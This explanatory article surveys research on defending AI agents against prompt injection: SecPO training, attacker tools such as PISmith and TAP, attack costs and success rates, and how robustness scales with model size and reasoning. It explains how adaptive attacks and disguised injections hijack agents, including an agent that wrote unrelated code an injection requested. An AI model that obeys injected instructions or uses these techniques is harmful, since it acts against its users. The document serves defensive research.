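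The success rate of AgentDojo's static attack fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. However, GCG still succeeded in 47.1% of cases in a separate test of instruction following, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks break the model. Nasr and colleagues' search broke it in 96% of scenarios. *PISmith* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, broke the smaller 8B version in nearly every case within ten attempts. More varied training material helps attackers too, and raised this attacker's single-attempt success rate from 87% to 99%.

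Such overconfidence was common at the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the developers of several defences had tested them on only a few known attacks, and that several had never tried an adaptive attack.

Meta-SecAlign's training on weak, fixed attacks made new attacks about six times as expensive in a later test, but it didn't stop many of them. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an adaptive attacker up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacker broke the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in 81.3% of them and the Meta-SecAlign version in 78.8%. The median successful attack took 13 attempts and cost $0.43 against the undefended model, compared with 53 attempts and $2.56 against the Meta-SecAlign version.

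### How SecPO changes the training

Chen and colleagues blame this on Meta-SecAlign's weak training attacks and on the formula it uses to learn from them.

The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a model to favour one answer over another. DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference, normally the same model before training. This keeps the trained model from drifting too far and losing its abilities. But in Meta-SecAlign, the reference also receives the attacked input, and because it has no defence, it tends to follow the injected instruction. The comparison therefore holds the model close to the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

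A better reference would ignore every injection and otherwise behave exactly like the original model. No such model exists, but its answers are available during training. The developer made each attacked input by adding an injection to a clean one. The ideal model would respond to the attacked input as if the injection weren't there, which is how the original model responds to the clean input. SecPO uses that response as its reference. For one training example, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

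loss = −log σ( β · [log p(good | attacked) − log p₀(good | clean)] − β · [log p(bad | attacked) − log p₀(bad | clean)] )

Here p is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it.

- The first bracket measures how much more likely the good answer is from the new model under attack than from the original model with no attack.
- The second bracket makes the same comparison for the bad answer.
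- Subtracting the second from the first gives a margin, which grows as the new model favours the good answer more strongly. The constant β, 0.1 in these experiments, sets the scale of the comparison with the reference.
- The logistic function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm then makes the loss large when the margin is negative and close to zero when it is high.

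DPO's formula is identical except that both p₀ terms use the attacked input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives the good answer a log-probability 60 higher than the bad one on the clean input, but 20 lower under attack. Partway through training, the new model gives the good answer a log-probability 20 higher under attack. DPO's margin is then 0.1 × (20 − (−20)) = 4, so the example has almost no further effect on the model. SecPO's margin is 0.1 × (20 − 60) = −4, so the example changes the model about 55 times as strongly.

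For any single example, DPO and SecPO push the model in the same direction. SecPO gives more weight to examples in which the injection sways the original model most, so raising DPO's learning rate wouldn't have the same effect. In a training run on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reduced the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700. The case for SecPO rests mainly on its test results, because the researchers' derivation of its formula assumes a particular statistical model of preferences, and they haven't shown that their training pairs fit it.

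### What the attack search costs

The second change is to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, SecPO runs eight searches at once, starting from different kinds of appeal. One Gemini model writes the injections, the model in training responds, and another Gemini model scores how far it obeyed. After 30 rounds, the searches have tried 240 injections, and the best one goes into the training example. The searches always target the current version of the model, so the attacks adapt as its defences change.

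With 19,157 examples, this comes to about 4.6 million trial injections. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, or 288 GPU-hours, which comes to less than $900 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The search also needs about nine million calls to the Gemini models. At an assumed tenth of a cent each, the calls would cost ten times as much as the processors. The total is still tiny compared with the compute OpenAI put into GPT-Red.

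Chen and colleagues saved the injections from this run and used them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. That took seven hours on eight processors, which would cost about $170 at the same price. They released the injections, so other developers can also skip the search, which is the most expensive step.

### How SecPO performed against new attacks

The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, which was trained only on the saved injections. Success is the share of cases the attacker broke within the number of attempts shown. The evolving search is the method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, and the trained attacker is PISmith.

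| Attack and setting | Attempts | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving search, AgentDojo | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Evolving search, instruction following | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search (TAP), instruction following | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker, instruction following | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Strong fixed attacks on agents (DTaP) | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

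Across the three adaptive attacks on instruction following, the highest success rate fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. The AgentDojo figure of 8.8% is seven scenarios out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. Even the upper end is far below Meta-SecAlign's 78.8%. The same attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, a much larger model with OpenAI's own protections, in 11.3% of scenarios, but a test of this size can't distinguish that rate from 8.8%.

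The model lost hardly any utility. Its average score on six benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following rose from 88.9% to 89.1%, and the largest fall was 0.9 percentage points. It completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks than before, and as many on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans based on what it reads. On the DTaP benchmark, it completed 74.5% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 65.8% for the undefended model.

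Both of SecPO's changes, the stronger training injections and the new formula, reduced attack success. When Chen and colleagues kept the DPO formula but trained Qwen on the stronger injections, the evolving search's success rate on instruction following fell from 93.7% to 60.9%. Adding the new formula lowered it to 13.3%. For PISmith, most of the drop came from the stronger injections, which cut its success rate from 94.0% to 6.5%. The new formula then reduced it to 1.8%.

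### How new the test attacks were

None of the attacks in the table appeared in SecPO's training, but the evolving search and TAP resemble the search used there, since all three use one language model to rewrite injections and another to score them. PISmith is a harder test because it learns by reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues trained a new PISmith attacker against each defended model. OpenAI has not reported doing this for GPT-5.6. But each PISmith attacker had only four billion parameters, was trained on 100 examples, and had ten attempts at each case.

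Better evidence of generalisation comes from tests in settings that the training left out. The training examples were simple requests with data attached, with no tools or multi-step tasks, yet the protection carried over to agents. It also carried over to images. An adaptive attack that writes instructions onto images succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the goal, against both the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign, but it never succeeded within 1,600 attempts against the SecPO model. A model that had only memorised phrases from its training attacks would be unlikely to do so well.

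The new formula, SecPO, didn't help against every attack. One attack on the Llama version used access to the model's parameters to find text that imitates its message markers. When both versions had trained on searched injections, it succeeded in 10.6% of cases with SecPO and 9.7% with DPO. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run this kind of attack, but an attacker who has only bought access to a commercial model can't.

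The attacks that still succeed mostly work like social engineering. Chen and colleagues examined seven from AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP, and found that the injections often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's documentation listed unrelated code as a requirement, and the agent wrote it while making the repair the user had asked for. The agent finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Training against these attacks is harder because agents often have to take steps that the user never mentioned.

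### What the training adds to the attacker's bill

In the AgentDojo test, the average successful attack cost $34.90 against SecPO and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. These averages leave out failed searches, which an attacker also has to pay for. If each failed search used all 800 attempts and cost as much per attempt as the successful ones, the attacker would have spent about $1,300 for each scenario broken with SecPO and about $18 with Meta-SecAlign. On this rough estimate, the training made a successful attack more than 70 times as expensive. The defence cost roughly $10,000, mostly for calls to the Gemini models.

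Those attacks used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is expensive. Chen and colleagues have since built a version of the attack with cheaper models, which can use the full budget on all 80 scenarios for less than $200. If this version also broke seven scenarios, each would cost the attacker less than $30. The $1,300 price may therefore not last, since cheaper attacking models could undo much of the gain without a new attack method.

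The defender's costs can fall in the same way. SecOPD, a different training method, works on models with reasoning switched on. When injections from the SecPO run replaced its developers' original training injections, the evolving search's attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and the attack success rate on DTaP fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Injections that a search had found against an 8B model were still useful for training a larger model with a different method, as one would expect if the models were learning something general.

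### Whether variety matters more than volume

More training attacks don't always make a better defence. *PIPETTE* compares PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that train a small model to write injections. The researchers ran each tool on the same 560 simulated tasks, saved every injection that worked, and trained defenders on them. PISmith looked like the better tool against Qwen3-4B, where it broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

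They trained on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions the original model had taken when it wasn't under attack. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. They then tested each defender on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks it hadn't trained on. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. The last column uses injections from PIPETTE's own tool.

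| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers think this is because PISmith had found a few tricks that work and kept rewording them. An attacker model earns the same reward for its thousandth success with one trick as for its first success with a new one. Both tools reward variety to some extent, but they measure it in the wording, so the attacker can earn that reward by changing a few phrases. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may fix a single weakness and leave the others unfixed.

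To test this explanation, they used language models to sort the successful injections by strategy, then scored how well those strategies accounted for a set of attacks from other sources. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped improving or drifted down after an early stage. PIPETTE's tool earns an extra reward when an injection succeeds through a strategy not already on its list, and its score reached about 0.6.

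The evidence for this account is thin. With only 40 tasks, each task changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The main difference, 27.5% against 47.5%, is 11 tasks against 19. The other three differences are one or two tasks each, and one is in the opposite direction. The researchers chose tasks on which simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages describe hard cases, not overall risk. They also say nobody has checked the strategy scores against human judgement, and that a lack of variety may not be the only cause.

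PIPETTE's own tool also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the best defence in all four setups. Its collection of attacks was both the largest and the most varied, so it is unclear how much each property contributed. A cleaner test of variety would be to train several defenders on the same number of injections, drawn from two strategies for one defender, ten for another and fifty for a third.

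Supervised training on the RL-Hammer collection cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. An agent that does so little is harder to misuse, so the supervised results also need careful interpretation. PIPETTE's full method, which adds feedback on individual words and teaches the model to check its sources before acting, avoided this loss. On Qwen3.6-27B, it cut the success rate of an evolving search of about 250 attempts from 70% to 5%, though the attacking model had only four billion parameters.

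*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that adding RL-Hammer's injections to a set of static training attacks made Qwen3-4B more resistant to the kinds of attack in the training set, but no more resistant to other kinds. Most of the added injections followed just two templates.

SecPO's protection spread widely even though all its training attacks came from one search method. That method searches separately for each of 19,157 examples and starts each search from several kinds of appeal, so its attacks are less likely to converge on one trick than those of a single trained attacker. If that variety is why SecPO generalises, developers can get enough of it without inventing many methods of attack. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

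### Training against past attackers

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together. To vary the attacks, it trains each against older versions of the other as well as the current one, so the defender keeps practising against attacks that the attacker no longer uses. The defender earns the full reward only for finishing the user's task safely, and gets a small penalty if it stays safe but leaves the task undone.

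The second stage uses the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It keeps only the runs in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task, and trains the defender to imitate those runs. On 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker, the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-9B fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after the first stage and to 0.2% after the second. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8%, then to 76.2%.

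Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating the stronger models, though in controlled comparisons the first stage made the second more effective. The attacker in this test could revise its injections during a task, but its weights were the same for every defender. The 0.2% is an impressive result against that attacker, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to one trained against the finished model.

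### A test that would settle the question

These results are strong evidence that training can protect against attacks it did not include. SecPO's protection extended to agents, images and a differently trained attacker, none of which were part of its training. But a defence that generalises to other existing attacks can still fail against a more patient or more inventive attacker, as SecAlign did.

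In a decisive test, researchers would freeze a defended model and give it to attackers unlike any in its training. These could include skilled people and models much larger than the defender. Some attackers could spread injections over several messages that reinforce one another, a method the Meta-SecAlign tests left out. Each attacker could train against the frozen model, with limits of perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts per scenario, and the researchers would record the cost of every success and failure.

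They would then repeat the test on versions of the model with two, four and eight times as much adversarial training. If unfamiliar attacks became more expensive along with familiar ones, the training would remain useful as new attacks appeared. If only the familiar attacks became more expensive, developers would have to train the model again for each new kind of attack. Howe and colleagues have studied whether training against one kind of attack protects against others in small text classifiers, where such experiments are much cheaper to run.

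The existing SecPO data weakly suggest that giving the same attacker ten times as many attempts would not achieve much. Four of the seven successful AgentDojo attacks needed no more than 96 attempts, and the remaining 700 or so attempts per scenario added only three more. The search seems to have stopped producing new approaches long before it reached its attempt limit. A different attacker might do better, and anyone can test this because Chen and colleagues have released the trained models.

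## Does adversarial training gain on attacks as models grow?

When an attacker and a defender both double their spending, the balance between them can change. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with a wall along a border. An invader can walk around half a wall, so a country that doubles its budget and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection.

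They work out the same effect for software flaws. In their simplest model, a program has a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each finds on average one flaw per unit of effort until none remain. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, with neither above N, then:

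expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 usable ones when each side spends one unit, 2.5 when each spends five, and none when each spends ten. More spending by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides find different flaws, but it helps the defender once the defender has found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

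Adversarial training could follow the same pattern if prompt injection depends on a limited number of tricks. The comparison is loose because a programmer can remove a flaw completely, while training usually only makes a trick less likely to work. The simple model also leaves out new flaws, and every new AI model may have weaknesses that the last one lacked. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether more spending will eventually favour the defender.

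Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending, D, by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If that minimum is c × D^s, where c is a constant and s is the cost slope, the ratio equals D^(1−s)/c. When s is below 1, the ratio rises with D, so growing budgets favour the attacker.

### A measurement on text classifiers

Howe and colleagues made the most direct measurement of a cost slope. They used classifiers, in this case language models that choose between two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Some came from Pythia, a family of open-weight research models, in ten sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Others came from Qwen2.5, a stronger family, with up to 14 billion parameters.

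The models were tested on six classification tasks. Two were spotting spam and telling whether a film review is positive. In another two, the model picked the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. In the last two, it checked whether a password matches and which of two words is longer. The attacker added a few tokens to the end of the text to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This resembles prompt injection, because a stranger's text changes how the model handles everything else, but a classifier has no tools and can only pick a label. Even tiny models do most of these tasks well, so the researchers could compare models that differed in size by a factor of about 1,500.

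Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the film-review task, GCG, the gradient-based search used against StruQ and SecAlign, succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth the size. Size made no difference on the word-length task.

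The researchers then trained the classifiers against attacks, in rounds:

1. They attacked 200 training examples, using the current version of the model as the target, and added the results to a growing pool.
2. They drew 1,000 examples from this pool and from ordinary text, favouring recent attacks and those the model handled worst.
3. They trained the model on these examples, saved a copy and started the next round.

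The search for attacks ran for 8 steps at the start of training and 64 at the end. The largest models went through 5 rounds of training and the smallest went through 60, to keep total compute similar. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within 5 rounds, and eventually fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

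Attackers also gained steadily from compute. Howe and colleagues describe the attack's progress with a simple curve:

odds of success = k × (attack compute)^a

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The exponent a measures how quickly the odds rise with compute. If a were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double the odds.

Finally, for each saved copy of a model, they calculated how much compute an attack on one text needed to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted this against the compute used for adversarial training. The slope was below 1 for every model size they plotted, so doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed.

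### Why larger models can still favour the defender

The same plot contains better news for defenders. As models grew, their lines moved up and to the left, so an attack cost more for a given amount of training. A developer who moves to a larger model can therefore gain on attackers even though the slope is below 1 at every size. Invented numbers show how:

| Defence compute | Attack compute needed, small model | Attack compute needed, model ten times larger |
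|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 400 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 200 |

Each column has a slope of 0.5. But a developer who goes from the small model with 100 units of training to the large one with 400 quadruples the defence compute and makes attacks ten times as expensive, which is a slope of about 1.7.

Real data give a similar figure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) is a preregistered reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' published results on Pythia models. It measures how much adversarial training each model size needs to hold a 128-step attack to a success rate of at most 10% on the spam task. Across eight sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as models grew.

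At Canale's target, an attacker needs roughly 128 steps for a 10% success rate whatever the model's size. Each step takes compute proportional to that size, so attacking a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute. Dividing 1 by 0.60 gives a slope across sizes of about 1.7, or between 1.3 and 2.4 using the ends of the interval.

The attacker doesn't need any more steps against the larger model, so the whole increase in the attacker's compute comes from running it. The defender also has to run the larger model to search for training attacks, but offsets some of the extra compute by needing fewer examples. Howe and colleagues find that larger models are more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, meaning that they reach the same level of resistance in fewer rounds, but those rounds use more compute in total.

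The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the larger model. That makes sense if the developer wants the larger model for other reasons. Nobody would build a model ten times larger just to make adversarial training more efficient, because adversarial training is such a small share of the total cost.

### How far the trend might continue

Howe and colleagues predict that attacks will eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continues as models grow. The prediction extrapolates from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

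The training recipe varied with model size. Small models went through many rounds against attacks that slowly grew stronger, which probably made their training less efficient than it could have been and exaggerated the advantage of large models. Canale tried to check this with the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds. The exponent was lower, at 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

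The exponent may also rise with model size. Canale's data curve slightly in that direction, though this could be chance (p = 0.06). The exponent would rise if the total cost of defence were the sum of several costs, each growing as a different power of model size. The fastest-growing cost might be negligible in small models but would dominate in large ones. Canale proves that, in this case, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the cost for larger ones.

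Better attacks or defences could also change these trends. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training attacks, and that methods which alter a model's internal activations instead of its input text might produce trends that favour the defender. A more efficient attack would favour the attacker. Many developers will keep using small models because they are fast and cheap, so they won't benefit from a trend that depends on models getting larger.

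### Attacks in new places

In training, the attack text always came at the end. Howe and colleagues also tested attacks placed 90% of the way through the text and at the beginning. Larger models kept most of their resistance at the 90% position, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning, although the researchers ran that resource-intensive test only once per model.

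This matters for agents because an attacker who controls one paragraph of a web page can choose where to put the injection. SecAlign had a related problem, which Meta-SecAlign largely fixed, with almost no downside, by varying the position of the training injections. The failures at the beginning of the text may therefore be due to narrow training data. Howe and colleagues didn't test whether more varied positions would have prevented them.

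Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its text one token at a time. Training on random tokens gave limited protection against GCG. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped larger models less. Canale found that no model trained on random tokens reached the 10% target against GCG, and that the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

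A developer who saves money by training on weak attacks may therefore get little protection. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model became more resistant to jailbreaks after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one its own size. Howe and colleagues found even lower slopes when the attack differed from the one used in training, so a slope measured with familiar attacks probably makes the defence look better than it is.

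### From classifiers to agents

A slope for spam filters may not apply to agents. A classifier reads one text and gives one answer, and the attacker wins by changing that answer. An agent reads many documents during a task and can take many actions, while the attacker usually wants a particular one. That could make agents harder to attack, because few of their mistakes would help the attacker. But agents also need to follow some of the instructions they read, which makes them harder to train.

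The 2% success target complicates the comparison, as does measuring attack compute per text but defence compute per model. An attacker who uses the plotted compute on each of 50 texts can expect to succeed with one, so the compute per success may be 50 times the amount shown. This doesn't affect the slope, because the factor is the same at every point. But the target limits the result to the easiest texts, about ten of the 500 in each test, and the slope for breaking half of them could be different.

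Howe and colleagues also tested how well Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes refuse harmful requests under attack. Here resistance did rise steadily with size. They think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. But they didn't measure a cost slope for this task.

### What size adds to the cost of a jailbreak

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes. The table gives the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of operations. These figures include the compute used by the judge, a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

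| Kind of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| A second model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. But much of that difference comes from the compute used in each attempt. Each step of the gradient-based search runs the target model on 128 candidate texts, so most of the compute for a step grows in proportion to the target's size. A template attack runs the target and the judge once each. The judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target, and accounts for most of the total when the target is small.

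The paper's cost formulas and average text lengths allow a rough separation of the cost of each step from the number of steps. If one step was enough to break half the cases on the smallest model, the cost of a step rose about 10-fold for gradient-based search, 1.4-fold for templates and 1.2-fold for rewriting, and the number of steps about doubled for all three. These estimates infer the judge's cost from the totals in the table, because the judge's stated input length would make a single step cost more than some of those totals.

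On this estimate, a model 14 times larger took about twice as many attempts to break, whichever attack was used. For an attacker who didn't need a judge, the computing needed for a template attack would rise nearly 30-fold, from about 0.25 trillion operations to 7 trillion, which is still a trivial amount. Many prompt injections need no judge, since an attacker who asks an agent to send an email can see whether it arrives.

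Larger size helped more against gradient-based search than against templates when the number of search attempts was limited. The search's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%. These figures can't be used to calculate a cost slope because they don't include the compute used for each model's safety training.

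### When later training makes attacks cheaper

A model's training can matter more than its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The figures again show how many trillions of operations an attack needs to reach 50% success.

| Stage | Cost, templates | Cost, rewriting | Cost, gradient-based search | Success within ten steps, templates |
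|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any chat training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% |
| After learning from example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached | 50% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% |

Training on example answers raised the cost of template attacks nearly sixfold, more than the 2.8-fold increase from model size among the Qwen models. The next two training stages then halved that cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may have made the models less likely to refuse.

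Training for safety can also have mixed results. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to resist attacks in ordinary language. Attacks based on rewriting became 43% more expensive, and those based on templates 16%. But gradient-based search succeeded within ten steps in 67% of cases against Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, compared with 36% against the original. A developer who tested only the kinds of attack used in training would have missed the increase.

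Agents show the same pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public contest, found that a model's robustness depended more on its family and training than on its general capability. Plotting robustness against size alone can therefore mislead, because a new model usually differs from the last one in training as well as size.

### Automated injections against agents

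Hofer and colleagues tested two of these methods on agents in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces: GCG, the attack behind the slopes from Howe and colleagues, and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection. GCG did badly. With injections tailored to one task, it succeeded in 23.0% of trials against Qwen3-4B, about half as often as TAP, and each search took about 1.5 hours, compared with 0.6 for TAP. When the researchers replaced the gradient-based suggestions with random ones, GCG did about as well or slightly better.

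Someone who wants to inject an agent therefore has little reason to use GCG, and the slope for plain-language attacks could be quite different, and may be worse for the defender. Google's adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 stopped nearly all random-token attacks but left many plain-language ones working. If that is typical, the effort needed for a GCG attack rises faster with training than the effort needed for the attacks people would actually use.

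Hofer and colleagues also tested larger models with injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B, choosing cases where the injection had worked on the original model. The figures are shares of trials in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Tailored to one task | Reusable across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search took place) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
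| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

Within the Qwen family, a model nearly 60 times larger still obeyed reusable injections more than half as often as the small one did. This weakens the argument that attacks on larger models take more compute. The slope of 1.7 across the Pythia models is based on the assumption that the attacker has to run the large model at every step. If a small related model is available, the attacker can do most of the search on that with far less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that this works less well for jailbreaks. Texts developed on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded in 15% of cases against Qwen3-8B, and further searching hardly helped.

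Attackers face a harder task when they have to search for injections on GPT-5 itself, but the low average success rates overstate the difficulty. Reusable TAP injections succeeded in 4.7% of trials against GPT-5, yet over four separate searches they worked at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Tailored injections had almost the same average, 4.5%, but worked on only about 14% of the combinations.

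Reusable injections took far less search time per broken combination than tailored ones. If the average search times also apply to GPT-5, four searches for reusable injections took about 10 hours and broke 24 combinations, or roughly 25 minutes for each. Tailored injections needed four searches for every combination, about 190 hours in all, and broke around 11, or some 17 hours for each. The 25-minute figure assumes an attacker who doesn't mind which of the 80 combinations works. An attacker with a single victim in mind would need luck and probably several tries, because most of these injections work only occasionally.

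GPT-5 differs from Qwen3-4B in its size, training and use of reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these protects it. One cause may be that GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, which stops an attack that needs the agent to act alone.

### The missing slope for prompt injection

No published study appears to have measured a cost slope for prompt injection itself, though researchers have measured parts of it. Wallace and colleagues show how the attacker and the defender each improve, but they don't plot the compute of one against the other. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, earlier called adversarial training a promising way to turn compute into robustness. They trained the attacker and the defender separately, and suspected that training both together at scale would work only if a program could check who had won. Otherwise, the two models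 might drift towards goals that have little to do with security.

The best data on attackers come from Kurakin and colleagues, whose strongest group of attacking agents broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Applying the odds formula from Howe and colleagues to these two points, with queries in place of compute, gives an exponent of about 1.6. With that exponent, if extra training halved the attacker's odds of success, the attacker could restore them with about 50% more queries. The training would have to cut the odds to about a third to make the attacker double the number of queries.

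An estimate from two points is crude, and the exponent would probably fall once only the hardest scenarios were left. The estimate also doesn't measure what it would cost the developer to halve the odds. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model with several amounts of adversarial training, attack each version, and repeat the experiment at several model sizes. This need not be very expensive. The SecPO training run cost roughly $10,000. At that price, training three sizes of an open-weight model with a quarter, half, one and two times as much adversarial training would cost a little over $100,000, plus the cost of the attacks.

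## Does more reasoning or capability help the defender?

Developers can also use compute for defence while the agent is working, by letting it reason for longer before it acts. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, before it answers or calls a tool. Developers can usually set how much it writes, so they could use more compute only when a task looks risky, which they can't do with adversarial training.

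Reasoning gives the model a chance to check whether an action serves the user's request. An agent about to send a file to a stranger may notice that the user didn't ask for that. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), which compares standard and reasoning models, describes the usual expectation that a reasoning model will notice that an injected command conflicts with its instructions and reject it. But the attacker's text also influences the reasoning, so the model can instead reason its way to obeying the command. Reasoning also makes a model better at difficult tasks, including those an attacker gives it.

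### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues ran the first large test of the idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attacks.

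Most of the tasks had one clearly right answer. In the math tasks, the researchers told the model to ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In the test most like an agent's work, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained injected instructions to output a single word instead.

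| Kind of attack | What the attacker spends | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Tokens | Success fell towards zero on mathematical tasks |
| A second model revises the attack after each failure | Up to 25 attempts | Success fell on clear-cut tasks, but not on requests for harmful information |
| Direct optimisation of the numbers that represent the text | Optimisation steps and size of the attack | Success fell on nearly all tasks, but large attacks still worked |
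| Injections on a web page | Number of injections | Success fell to zero in most settings |

The web-page result is the most relevant to agents, but it came from a fairly easy test. The attacker's budget was the number of injections on the page, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who keeps revising one injection.

Zaremba and colleagues also limit their claim to one requirement for safe behaviour, which is applying known rules in unfamiliar situations. The model also has to separate the parts of its input, and there have to be rules that it knows. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured is a failure to separate the parts of the input, and a model that mistakes a stranger's email for the user's request may reason carefully about how to fulfil it.

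### Where longer reasoning didn't help

Longer reasoning made little difference when the rule was unclear. An attacker seeking harmful information could rephrase the request until answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policies, and this took only a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the unclear policy boundary rather than to the model's weak resistance to attack. Agents face the same difficulty, because many of the injections that still succeeded against SecPO presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

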